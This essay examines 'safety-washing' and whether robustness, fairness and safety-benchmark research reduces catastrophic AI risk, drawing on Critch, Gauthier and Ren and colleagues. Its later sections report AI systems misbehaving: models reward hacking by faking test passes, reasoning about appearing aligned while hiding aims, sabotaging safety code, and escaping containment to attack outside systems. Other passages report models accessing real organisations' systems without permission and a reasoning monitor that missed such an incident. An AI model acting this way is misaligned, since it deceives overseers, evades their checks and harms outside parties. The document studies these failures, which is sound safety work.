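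Scholl accused a capabilities company of advertising itself as a safety company. The post does not mention robustness or fairness research. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, later used the word in a similar sense. It gives the example of a developer who improves a system's reasoning and advertises this as better adherence to human values, on the grounds that people prefer correct reasoning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the word to safety benchmarks on which a model can improve just by becoming more capable.

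People can make the second accusation against themselves. A commenter under Scholl's post had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. In hindsight, the trainee thought they had been trying to do something that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained idea of how it would lead to safe AI. Most people the trainee met in AI policy seemed to be making the same mistake, justifying their jobs by indirect benefits such as building the field, encouraging better norms or gaining influence for later. The trainee compared this to banning plastic straws, which lets people feel they are doing something about the climate.

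An employee of Hendrycks, who signs as TW123, replied that indirect effects are often very large, and that anyone can work out that straws are a tiny part of the problem, but nobody can say that about AI policy. This is a fair point. The reply also cited a billionaire who had funded AI safety research by first starting a cryptocurrency exchange, but that exchange, FTX, collapsed four months after the reply, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

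The third version comes closest to the charge of dilution. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023), a January post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined the word as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not true. A company might build a safety team, show it to reporters and give it little power. Or it might talk about "safety" when it means other things the public wants from AI, such as a lack of bias. Vaintrob feared that the word would lose its meaning, that people would go to work for harmful companies by mistake, and that everyone would feel safer than they were. Companies would also have less reason to do the expensive work if the label alone won them approval.

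A commenter objected that we can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter thought that making present systems less hateful might well help to make later ones less harmful, and that the word could be used to attack anyone who preferred a different approach. Vaintrob accepted the worry but distinguished three motives. One developer reduces sexist output as practice for controlling more dangerous systems. Another does it because sexism is bad. A third finds the hard problem too hard, works on sexism instead and calls it safety. Only the third troubled Vaintrob. The commenter then described a researcher who fits none of these cases, having looked into the arguments about extinction, found them flimsy, and chosen to work on present dangers for that reason. This researcher is literally making AI safer but could still be accused of safety-washing.

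People who dismiss the risk of extinction can use the word as easily as people who fear it. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied it to the British government's meeting at Bletchley Park, where catastrophic risk was high on the agenda. It criticized the prime minister for treating Elon Musk as an authority on AI despite Musk's record of ignoring safety engineers at Tesla. Public Seminar (2024) went further and called concern for the far future a form of ethics washing, because it draws attention away from present harms.

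### Whether it has to be deliberate

Scholl thought the clearest cases of greenwashing involve deception, but that some of the people who put up towel cards earnestly care about the environment. Later users of the word disagreed about whether such people count. In one online argument, a critic thought some papers by junior researchers on a fellowship at Anthropic would mostly help capabilities. A defender of the fellowship said that greenwashing means doing something for good publicity, so accidental safety-washing makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another defender, who knew many of the people involved and was confident that they cared about safety, heard the word as an attack on their character. If the papers were bad, the simplest explanation was that the researchers had made a mistake, and anyone who also alleged a corrupt motive needed further evidence.

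The critics answered that hardly anybody does this on purpose. A statistician at a tobacco company may sincerely believe an analysis that finds cigarettes harmless, and outsiders are still right to be suspicious of it. They defined safety-washing as research that an organisation's money and reputation have biased in its favour, whether or not the researcher notices. The defenders replied that some of Anthropic's staff had spent years worrying about AI before they took the job, whereas tobacco scientists had not usually done the same about cigarettes.

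The critics' definition can in principle be tested, because it implies that the mistakes of a company's safety researchers will mostly favour the company. If the researchers made ten independent errors, each as likely to hurt the company as to help it, the chance that all ten would help it would be $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. In practice the errors would not be independent, since colleagues read the same things and talk to each other. People who think that building powerful AI is fairly safe are also more likely to join a company that builds it, so their mistakes would favour the company even if money had no influence on them. A one-sided pattern is a good reason for outsiders to discount the research, but it does not establish what caused the bias.

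If a mislabelled paper convinces a donor that somebody is taking care of the hard problem, the donor will be wrong whether its author was cynical or sincere, so the charge of dilution can be judged without settling intent. Intent matters more for the remedy. Scholl's post gave the trainee in the European Parliament a word for the mistake, but a company that mislabels its work on purpose would learn nothing from the word.

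### The existential-risk questionnaire

Hendrycks commented under Scholl's post that he and his colleagues already had a remedy. The month before, Hendrycks and Mazeika had published a 15-question form in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) for authors to attach to any paper that they say reduces existential risk. Authors first explain how the work is supposed to do this, which dangers it affects directly or indirectly, and in what future situation it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They then tick boxes for certain weaknesses, such as relying on strong theoretical assumptions. Six questions are about whether the work improves safety more than general capabilities, because a more capable system may do better on a safety test and also be able to do more damage. For one of the six, authors must name a way in which the work could bring the danger closer.

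That question can produce useful admissions. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a form for *Jiminy Cricket*, their set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, they had modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 generated text faster, and they conceded on the form that this helped capabilities research. They considered the effect too minor to tick the box about advancing capabilities, but because they disclosed it, readers can judge that for themselves.

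They also filled in the form for a well-known paper by other people on training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples. They argued that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong objective will search that objective for every flaw, as an attacker would, so objectives will need the same kind of resistance. They admitted that the paper's tiny changes to images might have no bearing on this. The example shows that somebody can write a respectable case linking a paper to extinction risk without knowing whether the people who wrote it had extinction in mind.

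This was close to the objection of a commenter called Bird Concept, who remembered the safety questionnaires for student experiments in psychology. Nearly everyone did what they had already planned and then adjusted the answers just before the deadline. Bird Concept pointed to a form that Hendrycks had just linked to, in a paper on using AI to forecast events. The reason given in the form was that better forecasts could help political leaders make decisions in a turbulent world. Bird Concept wrote that at that level of abstraction you could find a way for most AI papers to reduce existential risk, whether or not they did. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions on AI and had given it up because it didn't seem to matter for alignment. If such forms became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something,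 and safety-washing would increase.

TW123 agreed that people would exploit the form but thought they could exploit vagueness more easily. Without a form, the forecasting paper's team could still tell funders that the work was relevant to safety, adjusting the story to each listener, and critics would have no written claim like the one Bird Concept had just quoted and attacked. TW123 wanted the forms only for papers that claimed to be about safety or whose authors wanted safety funding, so that nobody else would feel pressure to invent a connection. But TW123 conceded that no form could help if funders only checked that the boxes were ticked.

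Hendrycks and Mazeika also made the form easier to exploit by accepting indirect benefits. They argued that accidents in complex systems rarely have one root cause, and that requiring a direct link to a particular failure would exclude valuable work. An author may therefore answer that a paper improves "safety culture". In 2018, Critch had advised distrusting a long chain of maybes. Both positions are reasonable. Safety culture does prevent accidents in aviation and nuclear power, but almost any paper with "safety" in its title could claim to improve it.

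The answers about capabilities are easier to check. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what goes on inside language models, states that its method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. A reviewer could test that by running the model on ordinary tasks with and without the nudge.

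## Whether robustness and fairness research reduces catastrophic risk

Research on present systems could fail to make a catastrophe less likely for two different reasons. Companies might do the same work anyway because unreliable products do not sell, so a researcher worried about catastrophe would add little. Or the results might hold only for the systems studied and be useless for far more capable ones. Andrew Critch, whose 2018 email warned against flattering descriptions of ordinary work, relied mostly on the argument about companies when he graded research areas in 2020. Jon Gauthier had raised the doubt about more capable systems in 2018.

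### Critch's scores

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas out of ten for how much a contribution would help to prevent a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective". There were separate scores for how neglected each area had been in 2015, how neglected it was in 2020 and how neglected it would be in 2030. Six of the areas matter most here:

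| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Out-of-distribution robustness means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. Critch expected companies to use any progress on it mainly to release more AI products sooner. They need reliable products, so research on it would never lack funding. Critch also thought that researchers in the field rarely reflected on society and so overlooked the effects of the technology they helped to build.

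Preference learning, which uses people's choices or corrections to teach a system what they want, got the same score for a similar reason. Critch expected companies to use it to model customers just well enough to sell them things and get them to click on advertisements. He extended this reasoning to most alignment research, arguing that a company that can make a powerful system obey its users will release it earlier, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

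The high scores depend on what Critch called "governance demands", which are social and political pressures on AI developers, for example to make AI fair. A company can easily dismiss a demand that would take ten years of research to meet, but it has a much weaker excuse once researchers have published a method, and legislators can then reasonably require it. Fairness research helps companies meet a demand that already exists, and so gets the industry used to meeting demands. Critch added that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, so researchers who care about fairness may resist a hasty release that would concentrate power.

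Interpretability scored higher because it helps developers avoid misjudging their systems and could help rival countries check each other's systems. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and companies responsible for what their systems do. Critch pointed out that a pharmaceutical company needs permission to make a synthetic virus and must accept outside audits, whereas a technology company could build a dangerous algorithm in private with almost no regulation.

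These scores support neither side of the dispute. Someone who thought near-term research had diluted the alignment problem would hardly expect fairness to score twice as high as agent foundations. Critch had co-written MIRI's paper on logical induction but gave agent foundations only 3, because a deep understanding of decisions could just as easily help advertisers control public opinion. Critch did think it was the best of the ten areas for learning to think about extinction. Robustness, a central topic of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came last, which would be just as unwelcome to defenders of near-term work.

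### Objections to the scores

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Critch seemed to assume a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Under that assumption, research on reliability only brings the release forward. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a product when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough.

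Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by one point a year, and the company releases it when they total 10. The release comes after five years, with a reliability of 5. If extra research makes reliability rise by two points a year, the release comes after three years and four months, with a reliability of about 6.7. Under Critch's assumption, a company that insists on a reliability of 5 would release after two and a half years instead of five, and the product would be no safer. Critch accepted this description but answered that reliability matters so much more than other factors in real decisions that treating it as the only one is roughly right. The release comes earlier in both cases, so governments lose some time even if Christiano is right.

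Christiano also thought that robustness addressed a larger part of the danger than Critch allowed. Critch had calculated that if people hand over decisions to AI a million times, and want to be just 55% sure that none ends in disaster, each decision must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, since

$$0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55.$$

A system may behave well a thousand times under controlled conditions and stop doing so when conditions change. Christiano pointed out that robustness researchers study exactly this problem. Critch had mentioned the connection but counted it only as a reason to learn about the field.

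Rohin Shah, who ran the *Alignment Newsletter*, used Critch's own argument against the low scores. A governance demand usually has the form "make your systems satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase. Shah's example was a rule that a chatbot must almost never deceive people into thinking it is human. To comply, engineers must work out which behaviour counts as P, reward the system for it, and make sure the system keeps it up in new situations. That takes something close to preference learning, followed by robustness. This is the most damaging of the objections, because it shows that the areas at the top of Critch's list depend on those at the bottom.

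A commenter called Nisan expected that companies left to themselves would release systems with "slipshod alignment", good enough to pass an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but not to prevent a disaster. Daniel Filan criticised the high scores, arguing that some demands for regulation are unjust or useless, as when established companies persuade a regulator to keep competitors out, and that researchers should help to meet only the good ones. Critch agreed, but thought it mattered more that technical researchers had begun to think about fairness at all, since people fight less when things are fairer.

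Much of the disagreement arose because people expected different disasters. Christiano feared systems that competently do what nobody wants. Critch worried more about many systems that each obey their owners but together push society in a destructive direction. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, said the right priority depends on how hard each problem is and how soon people would solve it by default, and she wanted more detailed arguments about both.

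Critch was right that preference learning would soon stop being neglected. It became a standard way of turning text predictors into chatbots, and companies now spend heavily on it. But Christiano and Dario Amodei helped develop the method in 2017, partly out of concern about advanced AI, so its commercial success does not prove that companies would have had it as early without them.

The argument that companies will do the work anyway also concerns where one more researcher should go, and does not show that the work has no effect on the danger. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, treated commercial appeal as an advantage in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025). He argued that people are only as safe as the least safe model, and that several countries now have companies at the frontier. He therefore wanted safety techniques so useful that a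 developer who ignored them would fall behind.

### Gauthier's horses and cars

In the 2018 essay, written after a workshop that Open Philanthropy held for young AI researchers, Gauthier questioned a middle category of work, such as supervising learning systems and preventing side effects, which people often justified by its relevance to superintelligence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, is typical of this work. It turned several of the problems in *Concrete Problems* into tiny games on a grid, with one score that the program tries to maximise and another, hidden from it, that records whether it behaved as its designers wanted. Two standard learning programs did well on the visible score but failed the tests of side effects and reward hacking. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither program had any means of dealing with those problems, and argued that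 a program that misbehaves in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one.

Gauthier compared this research with attempts to clean up after horses. In the 1890s, more than a hundred thousand horses hauled people and freight in New York. Their manure dried into dust or washed into ground-floor flats, and the flies it attracted helped spread typhoid. A sensible planner would have tried to restrict horses or find better ways to remove the waste. Electric trams and cars eventually replaced the horses and brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, which nobody in the horse era could have worked on.

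A change of technology can therefore make a safety problem disappear, as it did with manure, or leave the problem in place and make the old solutions useless. Cars injure pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but improving the reins could not have led to airbags and traffic lights. Gauthier listed features of machine learning that might become obsolete, including reinforcement learning, training a system first and releasing it afterwards, and learning by small adjustments to a network, and expected most of them to be obsolete within decades.

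Some readers of drafts replied that safety research might itself bring about the change of technology. Gauthier thought this possible, for instance if work on resisting real attacks on road-sign recognition led to new kinds of system. But Gauthier added that much of this research "could be just as well branded as 'doing machine learning better'". On that view, calling it "safety" adds nothing and may give AI safety an undeserved bad reputation. Other readers thought that results might still apply after a change of technology. Gauthier accepted this for the most philosophical work but doubted it for the middle category.

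That gives theory an advantage, but theory also has a drawback. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues called the problems on MIRI's agenda "quite paradigm-agnostic", meaning that they do not depend on any one way of building AI. They added that even complete solutions to those problems would leave a gap between the theory and aligning real systems.

The near-term researchers' work has so far held up better than Gauthier expected, though only eight years have passed. Developers still train systems by small adjustments and use reinforcement learning. They have dropped another assumption on Gauthier's list, that a designer fixes in advance what each of a system's actions does, because a language model working as an agent can write any program and run it. The problems described in 2016 have held up much better under this change than the proposed solutions.

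### Reward hacking

In 2016 the standard example of reward hacking was an imaginary cleaning robot that switches off its camera. Reward hacking is now a routine problem for companies that train language models, and experiments suggest that it can lead to worse behaviour.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Amodei and Chris Olah had helped to found, reported what happens when a model learns to cheat. They took a model trained only to predict text and told it about some ways of cheating at programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to make a program quit early with a signal that makes the testing software record every test as passed.

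As the model learned the tricks, its scores also worsened on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody had trained it to do. Half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When the researchers gave it code from a safety research project to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed 75–90% of this wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated almost every time.

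The experiment deliberately used tasks with known flaws, so it shows what cheating can lead to, not how often ordinary training produces it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of ordinary training. In February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on one model after noticing that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also been piling up disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April the company froze its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them, including some that allowed cheating and others that did not work.

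Anthropic then repeated the experiment on a larger scale, training a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its enclosure, attacked outside systems to get the answers, and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. However, the trained model behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotaged research, unlike in 2025. The two experiments used different models and training, so cheating does not seem to lead to one fixed set of bad habits.

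Of the five problems, reward hacking is arguably the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it, since customers do not want programs that only appear to work, but Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. The company does not think reward hacking is the only cause of misalignment.

### Side effects

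In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find hidden information on a practice target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the testers had left the connection open by mistake.

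The company found two faults, one of which it called "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. This resembles the example of the cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that side effects would matter more as systems began to act directly on the world, since a person can ignore bad advice but cannot always undo an action.

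The other fault was biased reasoning, which has no counterpart in the vase example. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. For the most serious incident, researchers replayed the record from various points and edited it to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, became more likely to mention possible harm to real people but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. A different model realised during its exercise that its surroundings were real and stopped at once, though in most replays it continued. A third recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

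In a simulated version of the most serious case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A simulation may be a poor guide to how models act in real situations, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were serious but not "a new kind of misalignment". Each involved one model pursuing its assigned task without trying to hide what it had done. This supports the choice of problems in 2016 more than the fear of a machine with secret plans. Two of Anthropic's leaders helped choose those problems, which is a reason for caution about the company's verdict. METR, an independent group, has agreed to investigate.

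The solutions proposed in 2016 fared worse. Amodei and colleagues had hoped for a general penalty on changing the world that designers could reuse from task to task, because nobody can list in advance everything a system should leave alone. Anthropic's remedies in 2026 are stronger containment, software that blocks dangerous actions, more training in good conduct, and instructions that state exactly which systems are off limits. Those instructions come close to the lists that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Gauthier's point about airbags applies here, because the harmful side effects continued and the 2016 designs were of little use.

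The incidents also involved the two remaining problems, safe exploration and distributional shift. Developers now largely handle safe exploration by letting a model act freely inside a sealed environment, which works only if the environment is actually sealed. On distributional shift, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this bad.

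### Adversarial robustness and scalable oversight

Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, looked like the purest case of ordinary machine learning labeled as safety research. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, described progress on it as modest. The best ordinary classifier at the time got 91% of a standard set of photographs right. One of the best methods with a mathematical guarantee of robustness got 77.8% right when an attacker could make a minute change, and 54.6% when the change was slightly larger but still invisible to people. AlexNet, the network that began the boom in deep learning, had got 62% right on unaltered photographs in 2012.

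Greater ability did not solve the problem either. Researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere trained a program to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Theirs used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of it. They chose Go because they expected a Go program to be unusually hard to attack, since a player's purpose is to withstand an opponent.

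The essay mainly argues that vulnerability matters most in the systems that people use to supervise other systems. Many alignment plans rely on a helper, such as a model that scores the main model's answers during training. Training rewards the main model for exploiting any flaw in the helper, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued about flawed objectives. Reward hacking is then partly a failure of robustness, as are many failures of scalable oversight. Imitating human examples is safer because the model gains nothing by fooling a scorer, but it limits the model to about human ability. The essay gave rough odds of 20% that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the world, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

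Anthropic found a related weakness in 2026 when it tested a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. No attacker had designed that reasoning to fool the monitor. Anthropic reports that other monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably.

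So Critch's score of 1 for robustness now looks too low, at least for the robustness of overseers, though it was a fair judgement of what companies would do with better image classifiers. Knowledge from that research carried over, mainly that a system can be excellent on average and still fail badly against something that searches for its mistakes. The defences it produced have been much less useful.

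### Fairness

Fairness research became a large field, as Critch expected, and most of it still has nothing to do with extinction. But some of its results would hold however the technology changed. Critch's examples of valuable work included a 2017 paper in which Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score cannot all hold at once, except in special cases.

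Suppose a bank's program predicts who will fail to repay a loan. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would fail to repay, and in group B, 20 of 100. In each group, the program rejects 80% of the people who would fail to repay, and 80% of the people it rejects would have failed to repay. By these two measures it treats the groups alike. But in group A it rejects 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who would have repaid. In group B it rejects 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 who would have repaid. An applicant who would repay is therefore four times as likely to be rejected in group A as in group B. While the two groups repay at different rates, no improvement short of perfect prediction removes this conflict between measures of fairness, so even a far more capable system would face it, and somebody would have to choose which measure to give up.

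Fairness research offers a lesson about giving machines human values, because it shows that a designer cannot just tell a system to be fair. But it would do nothing to stop a system that ignored its instructions. The case for fairness research as protection against catastrophe therefore depends on Critch's argument about institutions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 offers some support for that argument, because legislators were able to add rules about larger harms to a law that began with ordinary ones. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, dealt mainly with systems such as those that screen job or loan applicants, and required developers to examine their data for bias. After general-purpose models became prominent, legislators added a duty for the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It is harder to say how much fairness researchers contributed to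 the law, since newspapers had also been reporting on biased systems for years.

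## Whether progress on safety measures was progress on safety

Researchers may work on a problem that matters for preventing a catastrophe without making progress on it. They usually demonstrate progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. If a new model gets a higher safety score than the last one, it may be safer, or it may only be better at tests in general.

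### How Ren and colleagues measured capability

Ren and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that some benchmarks enable safety-washing, tried to tell these explanations apart. They first ran 26 chat models, all free to download, on 12 tests of general ability, which covered school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then rescaled the models' scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

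Then they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from row to row. If $B$ is the rescaled table and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model $i$ is

$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on all 12 tests. A tiny Qwen model scored −7.56, and a large Mistral model scored 4.85.

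Next, they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For each benchmark they asked whether it ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score. They used Spearman's correlation, which for $n$ models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

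The calculation is easier to follow with five invented models and only two tests of ability:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Truthfulness test | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.93 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −0.73 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.47 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 1.20 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 1.93 | 70 | 40 |

Model E scored 80 on the knowledge test, where the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 14.1, so its rescaled score is 1.41. Its rescaled maths score is 1.32. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the method gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so E's capabilities score is $(1.41 + 1.32)/\sqrt{2} = 1.93$.

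The truthfulness test ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that B and C swap places. The squared differences in rank therefore add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. For jailbreaks the squared differences add up to 30, and the correlation is −0.5.

Suppose the truthfulness test asks about popular myths, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, and nobody trained any of the five models to be more honest. The stronger models score higher because they know more. A company that replaced B with E could still announce, with correct figures, that truthfulness had risen from 45% to 70%.

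### Which benchmarks rose with capability

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. Their results for chat models included these:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
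| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when deciding on loans, organ transplants and so on | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little preference for stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks that people wrote | −0.31 |
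| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking moves in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

For comparison, the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 0.82. The 12 tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA, which researchers commonly use to study truthfulness and deception, correlated more strongly with general ability than those tests typically did with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

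They also compared the safety scores with the computing power used to train each model. The results were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA, so a company could expect a better score on that benchmark simply from training a bigger model for longer.

Small differences in how researchers measure the same property can matter a great deal. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the Brier score splits into two parts:

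$$\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose one model gets 70% of its answers right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer, while another gets 90% right and assigns 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each, but their Brier scores are $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ and $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. This makes the second model look more than twice as well calibrated. Among the real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure using only the calibration error.

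### What the figures mean for the charge of dilution

The results do not fit the critics' picture of 2016–2019 very well. The critics often gave fairness as an example of work that was not really about safety, but the main bias benchmarks were fairly independent of capability. Resistance to adversarial examples did not simply rise with capability either. Ren and colleagues tested 63 image classifiers, most of them trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to a photograph. Resistance to such changes had a correlation of −0.42 with ordinary accuracy, probably because this training usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

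Another strand of robustness research did much worse. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers misclassify unusually often. Accuracy on it had a 0.98 correlation with ordinary accuracy, so in practice it was another accuracy test. Critch had expected companies to improve this sort of reliability for their own reasons, and the correlation suggests that they would have done so without anyone working on safety. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had helped create two benchmarks that did badly in it, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, and two that did well, MACHIAVELLI and WMDP.

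A benchmark's low correlation with general capabilities does not show that it measures anything relevant to catastrophe. A model's politeness, for example, may also be independent of its mathematical ability. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not guarantee a benchmark's quality, and their method cannot test the critics' complaint that fairness research addresses the wrong problem.

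The benchmarks for the topics closest to the critics' concerns, "alignment" and "scalable oversight", all had high correlations with capability, and Ren and colleagues called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning safety research. Their data do not support so broad a conclusion. On MT-Bench, one of the alignment benchmarks, an AI model grades how well another model handles 80 conversations. MIRI's researchers wanted a system that would keep the right goal after it became able to fool its overseers, and they would not have accepted a conversation grade as a measure of that. Ren and colleagues partly concede this, writing that if dangerous failures persist in more capable models, the existing alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

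The scalable oversight result is also weaker than it looks. GPQA and QuALITY scores record how well a model answers questions by itself. An oversight experiment uses the same questions to test, for example, whether a person who does not know the answer can judge better with an AI's help. An oversight method should be tested by how much it improves that person's judgement, which the study did not measure. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers had come to use "scalable oversight" for work that mostly made models better at mathematics. If so, the critics of 2016–2019 could have made the same complaint about this name as about "AI safety".

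The study favours experiment over theory. For most of the subjects, Hendrycks wrote out the arguments for and against working on them as part of AI safety. On robustness, for example, one side says that a truly intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks, and the other says that even people fall for optical illusions. These arguments were equally plausible for older attacks that reword a question and for newer jailbreaks, but scores on the reworded questions rose with capability and scores on the jailbreaks did not. One benchmark of reworded questions had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary questions it was based on, so the rewording added almost nothing to what the ordinary questions measured.

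### Why a high correlation is not proof of safety-washing

Suppose the makers of D and E in the invented example had trained them to be honest, and that without this training they would have scored 50 and 55 for truthfulness instead of 60 and 70. The ranking of the five models would be the same either way, and so would the correlation of 0.9. The method therefore does not show whether the test measures only knowledge or whether the makers of strong models used a real safety technique that others did not. Companies that can afford to train large models can also afford more safety research, so some real progress on safety is bound to arrive together with capability.

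The choice of models adds to this problem. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to one series, Qwen 1.5, and differ mainly in size. Their makers presumably trained them in much the same way, so differences in their safety scores probably come mostly from capability. Models with more varied safety training might have shown lower correlations.

The correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues think that the older robustness benchmarks may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models and stopped doing so as models improved. All 26 models were available by mid-2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact figures may no longer hold. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers keep rechecking the old benchmarks.

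A strongly negative correlation with capability also needs careful interpretation. A model gets a high safety score on WMDP by lacking knowledge, so the smallest and least knowledgeable models look safest. WMDP scores track capability as closely as TruthfulQA scores do, in the opposite direction. Nobody could use WMDP for safety-washing, because its safety scores fall as models improve, but it shows that a higher safety score on a benchmark may just mean a weaker model.

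A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still be useful if researchers compare a model only with itself, before and after applying a safety technique. Ren and colleagues accept this but don't trust it as a rule, because people ignore it once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, a test of bias, includes an easier set of questions whose answers are in the text, intended only for comparison with the harder set. Scores on the easier set have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

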